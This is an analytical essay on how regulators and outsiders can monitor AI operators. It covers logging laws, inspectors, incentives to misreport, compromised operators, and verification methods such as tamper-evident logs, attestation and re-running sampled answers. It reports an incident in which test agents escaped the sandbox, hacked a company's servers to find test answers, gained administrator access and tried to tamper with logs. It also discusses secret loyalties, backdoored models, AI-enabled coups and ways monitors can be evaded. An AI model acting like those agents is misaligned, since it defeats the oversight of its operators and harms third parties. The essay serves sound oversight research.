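The federal government has focused on AI models before their release. After President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the government review its models before release. Compliance with the order is voluntary, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. By autumn the administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the text by 13 October, and Conner says it is unknown which models the framework covers and who may read it.

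Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework creates any duties once customers are using a model. If it stops at release, it will have the limits that Rao and colleagues described for all pre-release testing. In that case, a company could pass the review and weaken its monitors the following week without breaking the framework.

### China's duties to keep logs and assist

China places its duties on the company that offers the service. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that run online services to keep network logs for at least six months. They must also give technical support to police and state-security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The law does not require a judge's order for this help.

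Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 add duties for services open to the public in mainland China. If a provider finds that a user is doing something illegal, it must warn the user or restrict the account, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. It must also stop its model from producing illegal content, retrain the model if necessary and report the problem. Officials can inspect the service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and supply technical and data support. A separate labelling rule, in force since September 2025, lets a user ask for AI-generated material without a visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

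Illegal content in China includes political speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A monitor that meets these rules therefore checks what citizens say as well as how the model behaves. The 2023 rules forbid companies from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that identify the user. This protects users more from the company than from the state, which can obtain the records the company lawfully holds. Like the EU's rules, the 2023 rules mostly don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

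### Inspectors who stay on site

Officials in China and the EU can visit an AI company, but neither system requires an inspector to stay there. United States nuclear regulation does require resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed them at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them office space and immediate access, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after several years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. American bank supervisors do something similar at the largest banks, where teams of examiners review internal records for much of the year.

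An inspector inside an AI company could check each day that the classifiers were running, compare the alerts with the incidents the company had reported, and ask an engineer why someone had raised a threshold. In New York, the office that will receive AI incident reports is part of the department that inspects the state's banks, but the RAISE Act does not give that office the same access to AI developers that bank examiners have to banks.

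Inspectors can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but the company had given the agency false information about its own checks of the lid. Finding a problem may also not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had identified many weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

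AI systems would be harder to inspect than a reactor. The servers may be hundreds of miles from the company's offices, and an administrator can change a monitor's settings in seconds and restore them before anybody looks. The inspector would need an account on the monitoring system and a history of changes that the company's administrators could not edit. Full access would also let a government official read private conversations without the warrant that police normally need. A law could limit the inspector to settings, alert totals and a sample of conversations with names removed, but it would then be harder to check whether individual alerts were correct.

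| | What the company must record or report | Minimum retention | Who may read it | Can officials enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Automatic logs; serious incidents | Six months for logs | Provider, deployer, authorities | Yes |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Risk documents; serious incidents | None for chats | AI Office | It can test the model, and inspect premises when it supervises the product |
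| California, New York and Illinois | Frameworks; incidents; internal-use summaries | Five years for redacted information; none for chats | State offices; the public sees redacted versions | No, but Illinois requires a private auditor |
| China, public AI services | Network logs; illegal uses | Six months for network logs | Regulators, police, security agencies | Yes |
| US nuclear plants, for comparison | Plant records; safety events | Varies by record | NRC inspectors | Inspectors work on site |

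### When the operator is its own observer

Under nearly all these AI laws, the first person to learn of an incident works for the company that would have to report it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company with poor monitors reaches that point less often, so it could honestly file no reports for a whole year.

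Supporters of these laws can reply that lying is expensive. The state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine companies for incorrect information. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Let C be what an honest report would cost a company in lost business, F the total penalty for hiding the incident and p the chance that somebody finds out. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident if

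p × F < C

Suppose an honest report would cost a company $5 million in lost sales and the chance of discovery is 10%. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for honesty to be cheaper, but New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, a much better deterrent.

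A company that is caught can face more than state fines. Victims can sue for negligence, as the Tumbler Ridge families have done, and prosecutors can bring fraud charges. The owner of Davis-Besse paid $28 million in 2006 to resolve a criminal case over its false statements. The Illinois and New York laws do not let victims sue for violations of the acts themselves, but they leave other legal claims intact. Customers may also leave a company they no longer trust.

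Audits instead raise p, the chance of discovery. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. If an annual audit raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $50 million to $10 million. That is still far more than Illinois can charge for a single violation, so lawsuits or the loss of customers would have to make up the difference.

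Even a large fine for false reports does little about a company that avoids looking for incidents, because the company can truthfully say it knows of none. A better remedy is a duty to monitor that an outsider can check. The EU's rules on monitoring after sale come closest, but they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Illinois's auditors could also check monitoring if developers put specific commitments to it in their frameworks. Without such checks, regulators would depend on employees who speak up or outsiders who test the system.

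A stricter duty to monitor would probably mean keeping more logs, and privacy advocates have good reason to object. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of almost everybody's calls and messages for between six months and two years. Those records did not include what people said, but an AI log may, and it can be obtained with a warrant or stolen for as long as the company keeps it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes protects people only partially.

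However, the model version, the monitor's settings, the number of alerts and the history of administrators' changes reveal little about users, so a law could require companies to keep these records for years and delete the conversations much sooner. An investigator who arrived a year after an incident could then find out whether the monitor had been running and who had changed it, but might no longer have the conversations needed to find out what it had missed.

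## When the operator itself is compromised

An operator is compromised when its systems, staff, leaders or government work against the people who rely on its monitoring. The operator usually keeps the record of its administrators' changes, which helps an investigator only if nobody has altered it. Legal orders also become less effective, because the operator's own staff normally carry them out. How much less effective depends on who inside the organisation is still honest.

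| What has gone wrong | Which monitoring rights fail | Does a legal order to the operator still help? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder has administrator access | The right to verify; the intruder may also share the other three | Yes, because the staff will cooperate, but the records may be false |
| One employee is dishonest | Any that come with the employee's job; colleagues keep theirs | Yes, if someone else carries it out |
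| The leaders act together | All four, for everybody outside | Only if staff defy the leaders or the police do the searching |
| A government commands the operator | All four, for everybody except that government | Only if it comes from a court that the government obeys |
| The operator's own AI systems act against it | The right to verify, and the others if the systems gain administrator access | Yes for records, but staff cannot stop a system they no longer control |

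### What an "all clear" is worth

Suppose a regulator believes an operator has a 5% chance of being compromised. Among 1,000 such operators, 50 would be compromised and 950 sound. If the regulator asks each one whether its monitors have found anything wrong, the sound operators truthfully report "all clear", and the compromised ones give the same answer. The regulator can't use these answers to tell the two groups apart, so the chance that any one operator is compromised is still 5%.

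Now suppose the regulator has a monitor that does not rely on the operator. It catches 80% of compromised operators and never raises a false alarm. It flags 40 of the 50, which leaves 10 compromised operators among the 960 where it finds nothing, or about 1%. If c is the starting chance and d the share that the monitor catches, then

chance of compromise when the monitor finds nothing = c × (1 − d) / (c × (1 − d) + 1 − c)

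For the operator's own report, d is zero, so the answer is simply c.

| Evidence | Compromised operators left | Sound operators left | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The operator reports "all clear" | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| An independent monitor finds nothing | 10 | 950 | about 1% |
| The same, but half the compromised operators control what reaches the monitor | 30 | 950 | about 3% |

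The monitor's independence matters as much as its accuracy. In the last row, it still catches 80% of the operators that cannot interfere with it, but none of those that can.

In practice, sound operators sometimes report problems. If 30% of them did so, 665 sound and 50 compromised operators would report "all clear", and the chance that an operator giving that report is compromised would rise to 7%. A spotless record is therefore a slight reason for suspicion in an industry where honest companies regularly find faults.

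These figures are invented. Nobody knows how many AI operators are compromised, and a real monitor would raise some false alarms. With a false alarm rate of only 1%, it would flag about 10 sound operators along with the 40 compromised ones.

### An intruder with administrator access

Phone companies faced this problem long before AI companies did, because many of them have equipment for carrying out wiretap orders. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, unknown people installed software in the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. The software used the network's built-in interception function to copy calls to phones that the intruders controlled. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and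 Spinellis reconstruct the case in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

The taps ran for more than five months before anyone discovered them, and the discovery was accidental. On 24 January 2005 a switch began to produce error messages about undelivered text messages. Vodafone asked the manufacturer, Ericsson, to investigate, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone had received the interception function in a routine upgrade but had not bought the program that phone companies use to manage lawful taps, so it lacked the usual way to check active taps against warrants.

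Vodafone's management told the government what had happened, but the investigators could not identify the intruders. The chief executive had ordered technicians to remove the software at once, which probably warned the intruders. In July the company destroyed the visitors' books from one of its exchanges under its normal retention policy, and wiped access logs when it upgraded two servers. The Greek authorities fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis could not tell whether the intruders had broken in from outside or had help from an employee.

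People at Vodafone would have cooperated with a legal order, but they knew nothing before January and had lost some of the evidence by August. The most useful order would have been one served in March to preserve records.

Twenty years later, hackers reached interception systems in the United States. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The companies included AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. The campaign became known as Salt Typhoon. Officials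 later advised Americans to use encrypted communications.

Information about court-ordered surveillance is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may reveal which of its agents the police are watching. The police also keep this information, and hackers have targeted their systems too. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes a breach of the networks the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Those networks hold data from electronic surveillance and personal details of the people under investigation. In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had probably used AI to breach American agencies including the FBI and the CIA, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026).

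An AI company's monitoring system would be just as attractive to intruders, because its logs hold users' private conversations and its alerts show whom the company suspects. An intruder with administrator access could read both. The company's staff would still have access, but they could no longer assume that the logs and alerts they saw were accurate.

The telecommunications cases are good evidence that intruders seek out monitoring equipment and sometimes reach it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the public hears only of intrusions that somebody discovered and disclosed.

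### One dishonest employee

An employee can compromise an operator without breaking in, by misusing legitimate access. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, California time, bypassing the company's review process. In February, Grok's instructions had been changed to make it ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed that change on an employee who had not asked colleagues for approval.

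Users noticed both changes quickly because they showed in Grok's public answers. A change to a monitor would be much harder for the public to notice. But colleagues would still have the right to read the logs and act on them, so one person can usually hide such a change only until someone else checks.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before anybody changed them, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. Outsiders can compare the published instructions with Grok's behaviour, but they cannot check that those instructions are the ones in use. xAI did not name the person behind the May change, so outsiders had only the company's word that it was unauthorised rather than a management decision.

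A legal order should work well against a single employee, unless that employee is the one who carries it out. In Italy in 2006, investigators uncovered an illegal surveillance programme that had reportedly tapped the phones of more than 5,000 people. They accused the head of security at Telecom Italia, the national phone company, of helping a senior military intelligence officer run it. All the wiretap requests that magistrates had authorised also went through the head of security. A magistrate investigating the illegal taps with a new order to the company would have been relying on one of the suspects to carry it out.

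Investigators can reduce this risk by addressing an order to the board or the company's outside lawyers, and by asking several employees separately for the same record. But they have to suspect an insider first. In the Italian case that took about ten years, if the programme began in 1996 as the authorities believe.

### Leaders acting together

A company's leaders decide which monitors the engineers install, what an auditor may read, which alerts lead to action and what the company tells its regulator. If those leaders collude, outsiders lose their rights in all four areas at once. Sending an order to the board is no use if the board is involved, and the lawyers who answer a court order take their instructions from the same leaders.

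Employees are then the main obstacle. Under US federal law, anybody who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, so an engineer who receives such an instruction has a strong reason to refuse it. The more people the leaders need, the more likely it is that somebody will talk. If n employees know about the misuse and each has a chance r of reporting it, then

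chance that nobody reports = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each employee has a 10% chance of revealing the misuse, it stays secret 12% of the time with 20 employees and 81% of the time with two. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which makes secrecy look harder than it is. Leaders can choose loyal staff, and an employee who sees nineteen colleagues keep quiet may do the same.

Police can search the premises and copy the servers themselves, without relying on anyone at the company. But they need evidence to get a warrant, and they need engineers who understand the system. If the company uses a cloud host, the host could also help them.

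No AI company's leaders are publicly known to have colluded to falsify their monitoring. But companies can mislead regulators even when inspectors work on site every day, as the false statements at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant showed.

### A government that commands the operator

A government with power over an operator can use the monitor without breaking it. If it orders a search for its opponents' names, all four rights work as intended but serve the government. Staff who obey may be acting legally, and secrecy rules can prevent them from warning anyone.

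Greece had a second surveillance scandal in 2022, and this time the state was responsible. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis had placed the National Intelligence Service under his own office after the 2019 election. In summer 2022 the European Parliament's technical staff checked the phone of Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader and member of that parliament, and found that somebody had tried to infect it with commercial spyware called Predator. It then emerged that the intelligence service had also been tapping Androulakis's calls, with a prosecutor's approval. Mitsotakis called the tap legal but wrong, and denied that the government had used Predator.

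In 2004 the intruders had to bypass the rules for lawful interception to listen to Greek politicians, whereas in the later case the intelligence service could follow those rules. The phone company would have had a valid order and no obvious reason to object. The discovery began with people who did not answer to the Greek government and had a reason to examine the phone.

A legal order still helps if the country has courts that will rule against the government and officials who will obey those rulings. Without them, an order from abroad is unlikely to be enforced against the operator, although a foreign court may have power over its cloud host or an overseas branch. The operator can also shut down, as Lavabit did. That protects users from further monitoring but also ends any monitoring of the AI system.

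A similar difficulty arises when a government runs the model itself. The Pentagon, for example, controls any records of Claude's part in the Minab strike.

### The operator's own AI systems

In the remaining case, the AI systems act against the staff and leaders who run them, who may all be honest. The best-documented example happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during internal testing.

ExploitGym tests how well AI agents can find and exploit faults in software. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure its models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, took part with reduced safeguards.

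The agents were supposed to have no open access to the internet. They gained it on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while looking for help.

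OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI let the testing continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a supporting service broke down, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
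| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems | It contained the intrusion and announced it publicly |
| 19–20 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to further unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the test, made the connection and informed Hugging Face |

The monitors did alert people at OpenAI, who had the power to stop the test but did not use it until a week after the break-in. According to the company's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how significant the agents' messages were. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points to OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation run after the May observations.

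OpenAI's monitoring was also limited at the time, covering the written reasoning of only some models, and mainly when its own staff used them for programming. It has since extended this monitoring to more of its training and testing. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But because OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind, the estimate is weak evidence of how well it would catch the next one. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they must now pause the activity that triggered it.

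By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Despite this access, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert the same day, which led the company to stop the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents also tried to tamper with logs.

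After that, the staff needed evidence from somewhere the agents had not reached, and Hugging Face supplied some of it. OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Both companies had also found the same outside account. OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected systems and had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings.

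Legal orders could help with the investigation but came too late to affect the break-in. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). People at OpenAI could still search their records and reply. But a court can stop an AI agent only by ordering its operator to stop it, and the order fails if the operator can't.

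OpenAI also invited in two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used the improvised message system. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. Even though the operator cooperated, the outsiders were entitled to read only what it had agreed to let them see.

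The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can gain administrator access inside a leading laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to blind its monitors for their own purposes, because they seem to have been trying only to pass the test. The conditions were also unusual. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public programming product could cut the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems by more than 99%. Still, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

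### AI in place of staff who might refuse

Leaders who want to misuse an AI system today need people to run it, and any of those people might refuse or report them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. The report is about attempts to seize control of a country, but its reasoning also applies to the staff who look after a monitor.

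Even dictators, they point out, depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. They describe three ways in which AI could change this:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve everybody but advance one person's interests.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

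In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some employees want it to have ethical limits, but managers reply that these would slow down the work. The system will later carry out unethical but legal instructions, which could include giving the next generation of models a secret loyalty. In the earlier calculation, replacing the engineers reduces the number of people who know about the misuse from 20 to perhaps two.

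Legal orders would also lose much of their force. Employees have a reason to follow an order even when their managers tell them not to, because they can go to prison for ignoring it. An AI system that has replaced them has no such reason, so the threat of punishment would apply only to the few people at the top.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two dangers also require governments and armies to give such systems important roles. AI systems have since come closer to having some of the necessary abilities. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together for days and found previously unknown software faults. However, controlling a country is much harder than breaking into one company, and armies may be slow to give software control of their weapons.

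Some critics think the AI itself is the greater danger. Leaders who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they would have few people left to check its work, and a system with aims of its own could keep the power. If an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, these critics would see that as a sign that efforts to align it had succeeded. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup is possible whether or not the AI is aligned. A system with hidden aims might help a leader overthrow the government and turn on the leader later.

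Others doubt that a small group could keep the best systems to itself for long, because rival laboratories tend to catch up and open models eventually gain similar abilities. If these abilities spread, a single dominant group would be less likely, but many more groups would have the means to cause serious disruption.

AI systems might also refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A model that reliably refused could be harder to bribe or frighten than an employee. But the leaders of an AI company control how it trains the next version, and they could choose not to train it to refuse.

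An outsider would then have to detect the change in the model itself. In January 2024 Anthropic's researchers showed that they could train models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In March 2025 the company described a trial audit in which four teams examined a model that other researchers had given a hidden aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions through an API, did not.

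AuditBench, a 2026 set of 56 test models, includes some with a secret loyalty to a particular country. The models don't admit to their planted behaviour when asked, and auditors' success varies greatly with how the researchers trained the models. These cases are all artificial, and no AI system in public use is known to have a secret loyalty. The three successful teams in the 2025 trial also had a developer that wanted them to succeed. Leaders who had planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to offer auditors only the access the fourth team had.

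## Monitoring that does not rely on the operator

A regulator who suspects an operator needs evidence that the operator cannot forge or withhold. It can come from equipment, such as a log that shows whether it has been altered or a device on a data centre's cables, and from people, such as outside evaluators and employees who speak up. All these methods require trusting somebody other than the operator, such as a chip maker. Most also require the operator to let somebody in for installation or inspection.

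### Logs that reveal changes

An administrator can usually delete an entry from an ordinary log without leaving a sign. A tamper-evident log links its entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from any piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

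hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 500 of 10,000, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An administrator who controls the whole file could alter entry 500 and recompute the fingerprints from there on. The operator therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, who stores a few dozen characters and cannot read the conversations from them. With hourly fingerprints, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour undetected. Months later, an auditor can recompute the chain and compare it with the outsider's copies.

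The technique is mature and is used for the certificates that identify websites. Companies that issue these certificates list them in public logs of this kind, and Google's Chrome browser has required this for new certificates since 2018. Google's engineers developed the system after intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google in 2011. The logs let a website's owner find false certificates that would otherwise stay hidden.

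Tamper-evident logs do not show when an event was never recorded. If an intruder switches off a monitor between two and three in the morning, the chain of entries stays intact, and the auditor sees an hour without entries, which could also mean that nothing happened. A "still running" entry every minute would expose the gap, unless the intruder can write those entries too. The chain also does not show whether an entry was true when it was written. Tamper-evident logs therefore protect well against a later cover-up, such as the agents' attempts to tamper with logs at OpenAI, but poorly against an operator that was dishonest from the start.

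### Sealed hardware and signed statements

Operators usually encrypt data on disks and networks, but a program needs readable data while it runs, so anybody who controls the machine can copy it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a processor that encrypts a virtual machine's memory under a key that stays inside the chip. The cloud company's software can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Nvidia built a similar mode into its H100 data-centre chip, so a language model can run with this protection. In 2024 tests, the company Phala measured a slowdown below 7% for most requests to a language model.

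A customer also needs to know what is running inside the seal. Remote attestation provides a signed statement about it:

1. The maker gives each chip a secret key at the factory and issues certificates that let outsiders recognise signatures from genuine chips.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. An outsider sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old statement.
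4. The processor signs the hash and the random number.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software that experts have inspected.
6. If both are correct, the outsider sends data in a form that only the attested machine can decrypt.

Apple has used this design since 2024 for AI requests that an iPhone cannot handle by itself. It publishes hashes of its server software in a tamper-evident log, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software appears there. WhatsApp introduced a similar system in 2025. Both companies built these systems to hide users' text from their own staff.

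The same steps can prove that a monitor is running. If an operator puts its classifier inside the sealed machine next to the model, so that the hash covers both, a regulator can confirm without reading any chats that the server runs the agreed classifier. As long as the hash also covers settings such as the threshold, the operator cannot weaken the classifier without changing the hash. But whoever approves the software decides what the monitor looks for. A government could approve a version that searches for its opponents' names, and attestation would confirm that this version was running.

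A signed statement covers only the machine that signs it. The operator could show the regulator an attested server and send suspicious traffic to a different one. Customers can protect their own traffic by refusing unattested servers, but the regulator needs another way to find out whether such servers exist. A correct hash also doesn't show that the software is free of faults, so a sealed classifier misses as many attacks as an unsealed one.

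### Physical attacks on the seal

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke this protection with cheap equipment. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

| Attack | Researchers | Approximate cost | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel servers; defeated attestation on AMD servers |
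| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs attestations on an Intel server with older memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Did the same with the newest type of memory; also recovered secret keys from protected AMD machines |

The attacks exploit a shortcut in the processors' memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out a key from them. TEE.fail used a stolen Intel key to forge attestations. This also undermined Nvidia's sealed mode, which relies on the server's main processor for attestation of the rest of the machine.

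Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks on the memory hardware, and AMD did not plan a fix. Nvidia pointed to the physical security of data centres as a further protection. These replies are reasonable for a bank that rents a server from Amazon and worries mainly about hackers, but they are little help to a regulator who suspects the owner of the servers, because the owner can open the machines and take as long as it likes. With a stolen key, the owner could sign false statements about other machines until the chip maker found out and cancelled the key.

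Attestation is therefore good evidence when the threat is a remote intruder or an employee who never enters the server room. If the threat is an operator that owns the building, attestation also needs sealed server cases and cameras, with inspectors to check both.

### Re-running a sample of answers

An outsider can also check the operator's work by running some of the recorded prompts through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results with the recorded answers. A mismatch could reveal that the operator had secretly replaced the model or changed its instructions. The outsider can check the monitor the same way, by running the agreed classifier on the recorded text and comparing its results with the recorded ones.

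Nobody needs to repeat everything. If the operator has falsified a fraction f of its answers and the outsider checks n of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance is about 95%. This assumes that the check recognises every false answer it examines.

| Share of answers falsified | Answers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
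| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The required sample size barely depends on total traffic, so a large service needs to check only a small fraction of its answers. But sampling is unlikely to catch targeted tampering. If an operator falsifies one answer to a politician out of 10 million answers, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

The outsider must choose the sample from the complete traffic, because an operator that knew which answers the outsider would check could falsify the others. The operator can show good faith by depositing a fingerprint of the day's log before the outsider draws the random sample, because it then cannot alter the chosen entries. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the log is complete, so the outsider also needs a separate count of the traffic or users' own copies of their conversations.

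Even when the operator is honest, an outsider may struggle to reproduce a model's answers exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how busy the server is. A small difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method of making the results repeatable. The method works when the outsider has the same model, software and type of chip, but large services often use a mixture of chips.

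The DiFR method tolerates small differences. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines the random numbers. If the operator discloses the seed, the outsider can recreate them and compute, for each token,

gap = highest total the outsider finds − outsider's total for the token the operator recorded

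The gap is zero when both choose the same token and small when rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. A large average gap suggests a different model or different settings. The outsider sets the threshold by measuring the gaps on trusted machines.

In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then imitated an operator that saves money by storing each of the model's weights in only four bits, which slightly changes its answers. Their method detected this from 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was less accurate at detecting a slight increase in the randomness setting when the honest servers used two types of chip. These results cover bugs, wrong settings and cheaper versions of a model. A model with a secret loyalty might differ from the original in very few answers,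 and the method could detect it only if the sample included one of them.

Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the outsider already has the full text and can process it in one pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that checking is typically three to ten times faster than generating.

A variant that uses fewer resources compares compressed fingerprints of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect the four-bit version. But it can't prove that the model wrote the answer. A dishonest operator could write a reply by hand, run it through the correct model and submit valid fingerprints.

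To re-run answers, the outsider needs private conversations and the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI guard closely. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to hand over the weights, but they are far too slow. With one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe, proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 23 days for the first stage and 18 for the second.

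Open-weight models are easier to check because anybody can obtain a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues tested companies that serve Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by sending them questions and regenerating the answers themselves. Such checks are worthwhile because some companies that serve the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's tool use only 61–72% by a rough measure. The tester doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but learns only how the operator handles the tester's own questions.

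### Devices on chips and cables

Governments that sign a treaty on AI would have to check data centres in countries they do not trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed combining six largely independent methods, including security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. They warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies, and that the equipment would need safeguards against abuse.

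A network device could solve the problem of incomplete logs. Inspectors would attach one to every cable leaving a group of servers, and it would store a fingerprint of each message. Later they would pick some messages at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching text for them to re-run. An operator that left a conversation out of its log could not explain the extra fingerprint. But traffic might leave by a cable the inspectors never found, so they would have to search the building and return from time to time. Both governments would need to examine the device's design, since either might suspect the other of using it to steal secrets.

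Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

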